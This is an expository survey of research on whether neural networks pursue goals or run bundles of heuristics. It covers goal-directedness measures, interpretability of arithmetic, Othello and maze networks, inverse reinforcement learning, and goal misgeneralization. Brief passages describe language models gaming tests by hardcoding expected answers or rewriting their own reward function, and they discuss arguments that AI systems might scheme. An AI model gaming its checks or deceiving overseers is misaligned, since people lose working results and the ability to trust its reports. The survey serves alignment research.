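The cart drives to e3 by following its table of moves, without computing anything about chargers, yet anyone watching will say it wants to get there. The skeptical view is that most trained networks work this way on a larger scale. They contain many heuristics that training kept because they worked, and the goal is part of the observer's description. The case for this view is partly conceptual, and concerns whether anyone can measure goal-directedness without first deciding what counts as a goal. The rest comes from researchers who examined the internals of networks and found narrow rules where the behavior had suggested something general.

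### Mice with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard test the formal measures on awkward cases, focusing mainly on MEG, the measure MacDermott and colleagues propose. In one case, the mouse's grid contains no cheese. No path is better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting cheese as any mouse could. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that an unqualified behavioral definition makes every system goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

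MEG already contains the qualification, because it is 0 for any goal that the system can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any behavior could get in this grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse is indifferent to cheese. They are right, because a mouse that would run to cheese and a mouse that would ignore it both score 0 when the grid has no cheese. A defender of MEG would tell the experimenter to add some.

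In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say it isn't clear that MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about goals a system can't affect covers this case, because the mouse's choice does affect its path. But MEG is 0 even without the theorem, since both directions have the same utility and the supposed goal therefore predicts the mouse's choice no better than guessing. As with the cheese, this holds only if the utility function ignores which side the mouse ends up on, and the experimenter can't tell from the mouse's behavior whether it should.

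It is harder to say how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a wide margin, or to win within an hour. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A defender can answer that experiments can distinguish between goals that predict different behavior. Suppose a tennis program can play safe and have a 99% chance of winning, or take risks and have a 95% chance of winning, but probably by a wider margin. It will play safe if its only goal is to win, and take risks if it gives enough weight to the margin.

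That answer works only for goals that someone thought to compare. MEG also gives no reason to prefer the simpler goal, because it doesn't penalize complexity, and adding more detailed versions of "win" to the candidates can never lower the highest score.

A second mouse makes even the calculation difficult. The mice move at the same time, and each smells the cheese and sees what the other decides. Their decisions therefore depend on each other, which puts a loop in the causal diagram, and MEG's definition doesn't allow loops. If the mice are competing, mouse b also has to work out whether mouse a is walking away from the cheese as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists can solve some such diagrams, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

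The loop is easy to remove. A real mouse reacts to what the other did a moment ago, so one can use separate variables for each moment. One can also hold mouse b's policy fixed and treat b as part of the grid. The resulting score is valid only while b keeps that policy, which is a limitation in cases such as a trading program whose competitors adapt to it.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which seems half right. The scores depend on which variables, candidate goals and environments someone chooses. But once those are fixed, anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same score, and whether the best-scoring goal predicts the system's next move is a factual question. They would rather observe systems in realistic simulations, which avoids defining goals but still requires someone to choose what to simulate.

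### Reading goal-directedness from activations

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to detect goal-directedness from inside a network. They begin with two ways of producing a policy at random. One picks any policy. The other picks a sparse reward function, which rewards only a few of the possible moves, and then takes a policy that is close to optimal for it. A policy π is goal-directed to the extent that the second process is more likely to produce it:

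G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | random choice).

Nobody can list every reward function, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate which process a policy came from. If the training data has equal numbers of policies from each process, and the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, then G = p/(1 − p). For example, a p of 0.9 gives a G of 9. In simulated environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature was whether the policy chose actions that kept it in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed did this less often.

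Xu and Rivera then adapted the idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained copies of it further on math problems, scoring some copies on every token and others on only one or ten random tokens per text. They trained a classifier to distinguish the three kinds of copy by their activations. On copies trained on a different set of math problems, the classifier still ranked the three kinds correctly by how sparsely they had been scored.

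Rajcic and Søgaard object that networks can pursue the same goal through very different internal arrangements, so a classifier that works on some networks may fail on others. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that looks for something yellow may be heading for cheese without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier did no better than chance at guessing the task from a network's weights.

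That experiment is less damaging to Xu and Rivera's result than it looks, because Rajcic and Søgaard used raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activations from copies of a single model. Raw weights are especially hard to interpret, since reordering the units in a network's hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. The bigger problem for Xu and Rivera is that their classifier detected how many tokens had counted in training. They don't show that the sparsely trained models plan further ahead or cope better with new situations, and they call their evidence preliminary.

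### Arithmetic from narrow rules

A language model that adds and subtracts correctly appears to have learned a general method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It used only numbers that the model encodes as a single token, up to 1,000 for the smaller Llama model. The model has to produce the answer in one pass.

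They first used activation patching to find the circuit responsible in the smaller Llama model. With everything outside the circuit set to its average activation, the model kept 96% of its performance. A probe could read the answer reliably only from the second half of the layers, so they looked at individual neurons there. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to get the answers right.

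Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a single number in the prompt, for instance when the first number is even.

Such rules can be precise when combined. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, fits the third.

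If the model works this way, removing the neurons for one pattern should mainly lower accuracy on the sums that fit that pattern. Accuracy on those sums fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. Removing neurons for several patterns that a sum fits lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for other patterns. In Pythia, removing 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

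This is good evidence that these models don't use the column method taught in schools. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently, and that they looked for patterns people easily recognize. A model also doesn't have to rely on this mechanism if it writes out its working or runs a calculator.

### A network that plays legal moves

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim research report, describes a similar set of heuristics in a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change sides. The network has eight layers and was trained only on lists of random legal moves, never on board states. Simple probes can still read the state of each square from its activations,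 and editing those activations changes its predictions to fit the edited board. These results can make it look as if the network keeps track of the board and applies the rules of the game.

Both steps seem to consist of many local rules. One of them is roughly "if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, treat B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to be the opponent's". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct its errors. Any of 1,036 patterns of pieces can make a move legal. For about 75% of these patterns, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detects a small group of patterns including that one.

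The evidence that the network uses these neurons is weaker. Switching off a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it supports by only 1.5% on average, though the probability of other moves changed by 0.03%. The researchers say they can't rule out a short general algorithm alongside the rules.

A commenter on the report questions whether a large set of local rules differs from an algorithm. A short program can find legal moves by looping through the squares and checking each direction. If a network ran all those checks at once, an experimenter would see hundreds of separate local tests and no sign of the loop that generates them. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. This seems the right question, and it applies to arithmetic too, because a range and enough remainders determine any whole number.

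Gaps in the rules suggest that no such description fits perfectly. OthelloGPT's top prediction is an illegal move about one time in 10,000, and some arithmetic neurons stay inactive for sums that fit their pattern, which are mistakes a short program would not make.

Another commenter attributes the heuristics to the network having too few layers. Working out the board move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. A network that saw the board directly might therefore learn an exact method, in which case these results wouldn't carry over to every network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, for example, found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a chess network represents future moves and relies on them in some positions. Also, neither doing sums nor listing legal moves involves steering toward an outcome, so applying findings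 about those tasks to goals is an argument by analogy.

### Whether reward becomes a goal

Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target. Reward strengthens routines, such as grabbing trash, that needn't refer to reward, which is a reason to expect heuristics even in networks that steer toward outcomes. Turner counts a system as a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward.

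One objection is that certain learning algorithms provably end up with the policy that maximizes reward. Turner replies that these proofs don't apply to realistic training, because a real system can't explore everything. A robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. And if it has never pressed its own reward button, training hasn't reinforced pressing it.

According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the writer gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement with Turner's essay is partly about which algorithms matter. A program that searches through future moves and scores them by predicted reward clearly aims at reward, or at its own estimate of it, but Turner's essay is mainly about other methods. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states a system steers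 toward from the measure of success used to adjust it. After training, a network keeps steering but is no longer adjusted, whereas people steer and learn at the same time. Reward can therefore be the measure of success without the network steering toward it.

Language models that cheat on their tasks are a harder case. A model asked to write a program may write code that just returns the answers the tests check for. Some readers thought this refuted Turner, who answered that exploiting a badly specified task is different from wanting reward for its own sake. Turner cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model could rewrite its own reward function and did so in fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner also conceded that language models have already learned about reward from text when reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward more easily than the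 original essay assumed. Cheating on tests is consistent with both exploiting a badly specified task and wanting reward for its own sake. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to offer the model reward without a passing result, or a passing result without reward.

### Are goals parts of a network?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject goal realism, their term for the idea that a network contains its goal as a part that causes its behavior. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a network learns heuristics that different situations activate, and that people may or may not find a goal that sums them up. Their essay disputes the argument that AI systems will probably scheme, or deceive people to pursue their own goals, because so many possible goals would lead to scheming. Belrose later explained that the criticism of goal realism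 was a fallback, aimed at readers who still thought it made sense to count goals this way.

Belrose and Pope argue that a separate "goal slot", whose contents could be swapped without changing the rest of the network, would be inefficient. The network would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it got another. This makes a fully general slot unlikely, but it doesn't rule out partial separation. Organisms, for example, have distinct organs even though evolution selects whole organisms. Carlsmith, whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope criticize, distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness, which allows for systems that pursue goals without a separate slot.

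They also argue that an internal objective may have little to do with what a system achieves. In their example, a hospital's planning system has a language model write N plans for an operation, scores each with a classifier that estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With few plans, the result depends mostly on what the language model tends to write. With a huge number, the chosen plan is likely to be one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating.

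The example shows that describing the system as minimizing the risk of lawsuits would be misleading. It is weaker evidence against internal objectives, because someone could predict the endless cleaning if they knew that the system searches for low classifier scores and how the classifier behaves on strange plans.

Belrose and Pope's other example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. They answer that no precise inner goal settles this, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This answer doesn't cover unlikely situations, where predictions are most useful. A commenter on the essay cites birth rates of 0.78 children per woman in Korea and 1.0 in China as a sign of how far behavior can depart from what evolution selected for when conditions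 change.

Belrose and Pope defend putting behavior first by arguing that a system's goal can't change unless its behavior changes in some possible situation. Even if so, those situations include ones nobody has tried, and what a network would do in them depends on its weights. One commenter notes that people seem to have internal goals, since some change to a person's brain could make them consistently pursue something else. Another disputes the charge that goal realism is unfalsifiable, because better tools for examining networks might show whether a given network has an internal goal.

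Belrose and Pope propose predicting a network's goals from its training data. A network that imitates examples of people pursuing a goal will usually act as though it pursues a similar one. They acknowledge that training data can contain conflicting patterns, and that nobody knows which the network will follow in unfamiliar situations.

### Where behavior should break down

The skeptical view predicts distinctive failures. Suppose training adds a detour to the cart's rule, so that when something blocks its way sideways, it goes up one square and tries again. The cart starts on b3, and the charger is on e3.

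| Squares the wall fills | Planner | Rule with a detour |
|---|---|---|
| c3 | arrives in 5 moves | arrives in 5 moves |
| c3 and c4 | arrives in 5 moves | arrives in 7 moves |
| c3, c4 and c5 | arrives in 5 moves | gets stuck on b5 |

Someone who describes this cart as seeking the charger will predict its behavior correctly in the first two cases and then incorrectly in the next. If the cart were a planner with the wrong goal, it would take an efficient route to the wrong square. A set of heuristics should instead become less efficient as conditions move away from training, then fail in some specific way, such as pushing against the top edge of the grid. The unnecessarily long route in the second row is therefore a useful warning that the description may fail further from training.

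Damage should also affect a planner and a set of heuristics differently. Breaking the part of a planner that scores routes should spoil most of its trips, while removing one heuristic should spoil only the cases it handles. The arithmetic results roughly fit the second pattern, but removing neurons also hurt performance on some sums that didn't match them.

Predicting which inputs will fail has proved harder. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether models get a sum wrong because too few heuristics apply to it, and found that more heuristic neurons applied, on average, to the sums that the model got wrong. Those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, but an experimenter can learn this only by running the model and measuring their activations. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* offers the idea that illegal moves come from rare positions only as a suggestion for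 future work. Anyone can use the cart's two-line rule to work out exactly where it will get stuck, but nobody can yet do the same with thousands of overlapping rules. For most sums, it is therefore still easier to predict that the model will give the right answer than to work out its answer from the heuristics.

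## Can observed behavior show what a network will do in new situations?

In training, the cart's table, rule and planner make the same moves, so watching them only there can't show which one will get around a wall. The predictive and search views differ on how serious this is. The predictive view treats a goal as a tool for prediction, so a goal inferred from enough behavior should keep working in new situations. On the search view, an optimizer is something that searches, and behavior is only indirect evidence of that, so a tester has to look inside the network. Researchers have worked out how much behavior reveals under various assumptions, and have tested trained networks in situations where training had not determined the goal.

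### Telling goals from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behavior. This is difficult because behavior depends on both what the agent wants and how well it pursues that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat these as two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and limitations. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

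Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because a planner can output π whatever reward function it receives. The usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure each pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They show that three useless pairs are always among the shortest. In the first, the reward is always zero and the planner just outputs π. In the second, the reward function rewards exactly the moves in π, and the planner picks the moves with the highest reward. In the third, the reward function penalizes exactly those moves, and the planner picks the moves with the lowest reward. The program for each of these pairs is only slightly longer than the shortest program for π. No pair can have a much shorter program than π does, because running the pair's planner on its reward function produces π.

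Preferring simpler explanations doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite either. If we replace the reward function R with −R, and the planner p with one that treats every reward function as its negative, the two minus signs cancel and the behavior is the same. For example, a chess program that is good at winning makes the same moves as one whose goal is to lose but which always chooses the worst moves for losing. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of what a person wants is longer than the useless ones, because it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate.

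The result is less of a problem for predicting a network than it sounds, because the observer in the theorem already knows what the agent does in every situation, and all the compatible pairs agree on that. The choice of pair matters once something changes the planner. Suppose further training makes both chess programs better at planning without changing their goals. The one whose goal is to win will win more and the one whose goal is to lose will start losing, although an observer could not have distinguished them by their earlier games.

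An observer of a real network has usually seen only part of its policy. A preference for short programs can then help, since the shortest program that fits the moves so far may well contain a planner and a goal. But this preference doesn't show which part of the program is the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't get these assumptions from any amount of observation. They take the fact that people often agree about one another's motives as evidence that people already share such assumptions.

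### What extra assumptions buy

The strongest assumption is that the agent makes no mistakes. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if this is true and an observer can choose the environments, the observer can recover the reward function except for its units, and these don't affect which policy is best.

The experimenter first groups the states into pairs and lets the agent choose between staying in its current state and switching to the other state in the pair. This shows which state of each pair the agent prefers, and repeating the process with the preferred states finds the best one. The same method finds the worst. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the two options are about equally attractive.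 The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. For the cart's 25 squares, five experiments would find the best square, five the worst, and seven more would determine every other square's reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

No one can build such environments for a real mouse. Amin and Singh ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only add walls. The highest reward was 10, and even the best inference from a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

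A tester with a copy of a network and a simulator has much more freedom to choose environments, but the network may not behave optimally in them. Suppose a tester runs the cart's rule twice from a3. On the open grid, the cart drives to e3. With a wall on c3, it pushes against the wall from b3 forever. If the cart is optimal, b3 must also have a reward. With a discount factor of 0.8 (each step of delay takes a fifth off a reward's value), a reward for b3 half as large as the one for e3 explains both runs, because from b3 the reward for e3 is worth three more moves but not five. If this were the cart's goal, it would stop on b3 when the wall is on d3 instead. It actually pushes against the wall from c3.

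Most methods allow for mistakes by the agent. A common assumption, similar to the one behind MEG, is that the agent picks better actions more often, to a degree set by its competence β. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that guessing β wrong does no harm, because the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that any error in the observer's assumed discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. Small errors about what the agent's actions lead to can have the same effect.

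Suppose we add 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function that scores states. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will act as before, because the added terms cancel along any path except for the first. An agent with a factor of 0.91 will act as if each move had also earned −0.01Φ(s′), and Φ can be large enough for this to outweigh the original reward. So two reward functions can look equivalent to an observer who assumes a factor of 0.9, yet make an agent whose factor is really 0.91 do opposite things.

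This kind of error is hard to notice before the environment changes, because the inferred reward function still reproduces all the observed behavior. These are worst cases, though. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which a wrong model of the agent led to large errors, but a less wrong model led to smaller ones.

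### A known goal and unknown beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer already knows most of what has been in dispute so far. The observer knows the agent's utility, that the agent maximizes it, and how often each outcome follows each decision in training. The only unknown is the agent's world model, which determines what the agent expects its actions to cause. They represent the world model as a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of other variables and of unobserved factors. This model only has to fit the agent's behavior, and needn't resemble anything inside the network.

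An agent is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision. Formally, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V is all the variables, P_d gives their real probabilities after d, and P̂_d gives their probabilities in the agent's world model. An agent is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative in every world model consistent with the evidence.

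Their Theorem 1 covers changes that fix some variables Z at a value z. Suppose utility Y lies between 0 and 1 and the agent sees the context c. For each decision d, let p_d be the probability in training that the context is c and Z is z, let m_d be the average utility in those cases, and let q_d be the probability that Z has some other value. The observer can rule out a decision d\* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

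m_d p_d / (p_d + q_d) − (m_d\* p_d\* + q_d\*) / (p_d\* + q_d\*) > 0.

The first fraction is the least the agent might expect from d, and the second is the most it might expect from d\*. The cases counted in q don't show what would have happened with Z at z, so the theorem treats them as total failures for d and complete successes for d\*. The observer can rule out d\* only if the first fraction is still larger than the second.

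Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and Z is the patient's blood pressure, also 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart directly. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table gives the outcome for each type under treatment 0 and then treatment 1.

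| Patient type | Z in training | Y in training | Y with Z fixed at 1, world model A | Y with Z fixed at 1, world model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both world models predict the training outcomes exactly, so in training the AI prefers treatment 1 whichever model it has. The models also agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They disagree about the other three types, for whom nobody has seen what happens when Z is 1. With Z fixed at 1, an AI with model A expects 0.2 from treatment 0 and 0.8 from treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 0.8 from treatment 0 and 0.4 from treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 0. An observer who has seen every decision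 and outcome in training can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

Theorem 1 gives the same result. With no context, its left side for ruling out treatment 0 is the probability that Z and Y are both 1 under treatment 1, plus the probability that Z is 1 and Y is 0 under treatment 0, minus 1. That is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. For ruling out treatment 1, it is −0.8. If more patients had Z at 1 in training, and each treatment still worked as well for them, the observer could rule out treatment 0 once these patients made up more than two thirds of the total.

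Behavior is harder to predict under other changes. If the AI learns that something about Z has changed but not what, no behavior in training can rule out any decision. The bounds also get looser if the AI pursues a proxy. If the proxy is 1 at least 90% of the time when Y is 1, the two bounds fall to −0.64 and −0.82. With no known relationship between Y and the proxy, they fall to −1 and rule nothing out. The bounds tighten if the AI is also grounded in environments where experimenters have already fixed some of the variables.

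These limits apply to every world model that fits, however odd. An observer with good reason to think some models more likely than others could still make a reasonable guess about what the AI will choose, but simplicity gives little reason to prefer model A or B, since they look about equally complicated. The observer could also run a copy of the AI on simulated patients with Z fixed at 1, if the simulation is good enough.

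### Competent networks that pursue something else

Training can leave a network's goal undetermined, as its beliefs were in the medical example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a training environment doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a very different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in other environments. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrates it in simple video games with randomly generated levels.

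| Game | In training | New situation | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin is at the right end of the level | the coin is anywhere | ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | the cheese is in the top right corner | the cheese is anywhere | went to the top right corner |
| Maze with objects | the target is a yellow line | a yellow gem and a red line | chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs |
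| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys; reward for opening chests | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In all four games, the network still dodged obstacles or found its way through mazes. In the last one, it sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

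Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward combined with behavior that the agents-and-devices calculation attributes to an agent. They checked it on simulated paths through a small grid. For a path to the target's old location, the agent description scored 14.1 and the device description 30 (lower is better). For a path that got stuck, the agent description scored 72 and the device description 69. So the calculation can distinguish a competent system with the wrong goal from an incompetent one, but only after someone has moved the target.

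Identifying the new goal takes further experiments. In CoinRun, the network might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the network went through it all 114 times it got there. The network's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change them. Someone looking for the goal inside the network might therefore have predicted that it would stop at the wall. Finding a part that scores situations is not enough to predict what a network will do, because its moves may not follow the scores.

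Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the resulting network went for coins wherever they were. Variety helps when the candidate goals lead to different behavior in the added situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts levels of the keys-and-chests game by this criterion. With 3 keys and 10 chests, a network for which keys are a goal in themselves plays much like one whose only goal is chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the first network takes long detours.

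These results partly support the predictive view. An observer who has seen the network play a few levels with the coin moved can use a short description, "it goes right", to predict its path through thousands of others. But the training runs alone gave no reason to prefer that description to "it wants the coin". Langosco and colleagues also say that their work doesn't demonstrate learned optimizers.

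### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), a group supervised by Turner, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which has 3.5 million parameters. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. They ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so neither "it wants the cheese" nor "it wants the corner" describes it well.

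Whether the network went to the cheese depended partly on the maze. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps between them. That distance should be irrelevant to a planner, since it can't move through walls. The behavior looks more like a tendency triggered by seeing cheese nearby.

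About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, that track the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze, as in activation patching. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the moves mainly, though not only, through the cheese's position.

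Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a chosen part of the maze, though squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder targets. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. Subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the activations often made the network ignore the cheese, but adding that difference did not strengthen the network's tendency to go to it. A similar edit for the corner drew the network there when added, but did not push it away when subtracted.

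Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. A skeptic could call these goals heuristics, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two descriptions, because both predict that editing the cheese's position will redirect the network. The experiments also don't show that the network searches, because the cart's rule would pass the same test.

Looking inside the network showed that changing one activation redirects it, which no record of ordinary runs would have revealed. For ordinary runs, however, the paper's best prediction of whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner comes from measuring the mazes. The paper reports no test of whether activations would predict that choice any better.

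### From competence to a world model

The reverse question is whether a network that copes with many situations must contain a model of its world. Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* proved a result of this kind for decision-makers that respond optimally to many changes in their environment. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), proves one for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals in one environment, and concludes that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

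The cart shows why this might be true. A table of the right move for every position of the cart and the charger on an open grid has 600 entries. In 80 of them, the charger is on a square next to the cart. If the entry for a cart on a3 and a charger on b3 is "right", moving right from a3 must lead to b3. Together, those 80 entries give a complete map of the grid. On an icy grid, where moves sometimes fail, an observer could set longer goals by having the agent bet either that a move will fail at most r times in n tries or that it will fail more often. The value of r at which the agent changes its bet shows the failure rate it acts on, to within about 1/n.

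The medical AI's behavior revealed so much less about its beliefs because it had one goal in one environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that even with many goals, no method based on the policy alone can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the depth of the goals. If the agent isn't reliably competent at those goals, one can also construct a false world model that fits its policy as well as the true one does.

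A policy can contain a world model in this sense without doing any search. The table of 600 moves contains a map, but it only looks up moves, much like Block's machine with its stored conversations. *General agents contain world models* states that its theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not how the agent uses it. The paper also says that deliberate planning isn't necessary in every situation. Its proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, so it doesn't directly apply to a network that has to infer what it can't see. If the theorem shows that a network has a world model, we can expect the network to be competent at the goals it already handles, but we can't assume that it will find its way around a new kind of obstacle.

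### What would settle it

Researchers could test the two views against each other by choosing a network and a set of new situations in advance. One team could watch the network in any other situations, and a second team could also examine and edit its activations. Before the test, both teams would write down a probability for each action the network might take. Each team would then be scored on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the network took. None of these studies ran such a test. The maze networks would be a good place to start, because there are 15 of them, trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes, and a prediction based on behavior alone already reaches 82.4% accuracy on one of them.

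If the first team did as well as the second, that would suggest that behavior is enough wherever testers can stage situations in which the candidate goals lead to different actions. Looking inside the network helps more where they can't, such as when nobody knows how patients will respond to a new combination of drugs. An observer of the medical AI would then want to know what outcome it predicts for each treatment with Z fixed at 1. If a probe read 0.2 and 0.8 from its activations, and swapping those two numbers reversed its choice, that would be good evidence that it has model A and will choose treatment 1.

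## Do game-playing networks search, and does the search decide their moves?

Looking inside a network helps us predict its behavior only if what we find controls that behavior. The best-studied cases are a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and one that plays chess. The Sokoban network has something close to the generator, evaluator and selector that the search view requires. The chess network looks ahead, but in thousands of positions its middle layers favor the winning move and its last layers replace it with another.

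### A network that pushes boxes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the rules or a search algorithm. The network's memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. The network runs through its layers three times before every move, and it keeps its memory from one move to the next. Each pass through a layer carries information mostly to neighboring squares, so working out a long route takes time.

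Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior, partly because a definition based on mechanism might exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. Their network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when they gave it extra time by forcing it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from waiting.

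Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained the network and found that six idle steps raised its solve rate by 4.7%. The extra time seems to prevent greedy mistakes. When the network failed a level that it could solve with the idle steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

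The network often walks in a circle before touching a box. Forcing it to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers retrained it with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it stood still more often, but the total time it spent stalling stayed about the same. Every step reduces the reward, so someone who predicted the network's moves from the reward alone would not expect it to circle. The behavior makes sense only if one also knows that the network needs time to compute.

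### The plan in its memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for plans in their own copy of the network. For each square, one probe predicted which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicted the direction of the agent's next step onto it. Each probe used only one layer's 32 activations for that square. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes given the raw board instead did far worse, so the probes on activations were not simply computing the routes themselves. When the agent was forced to stay idle for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate.

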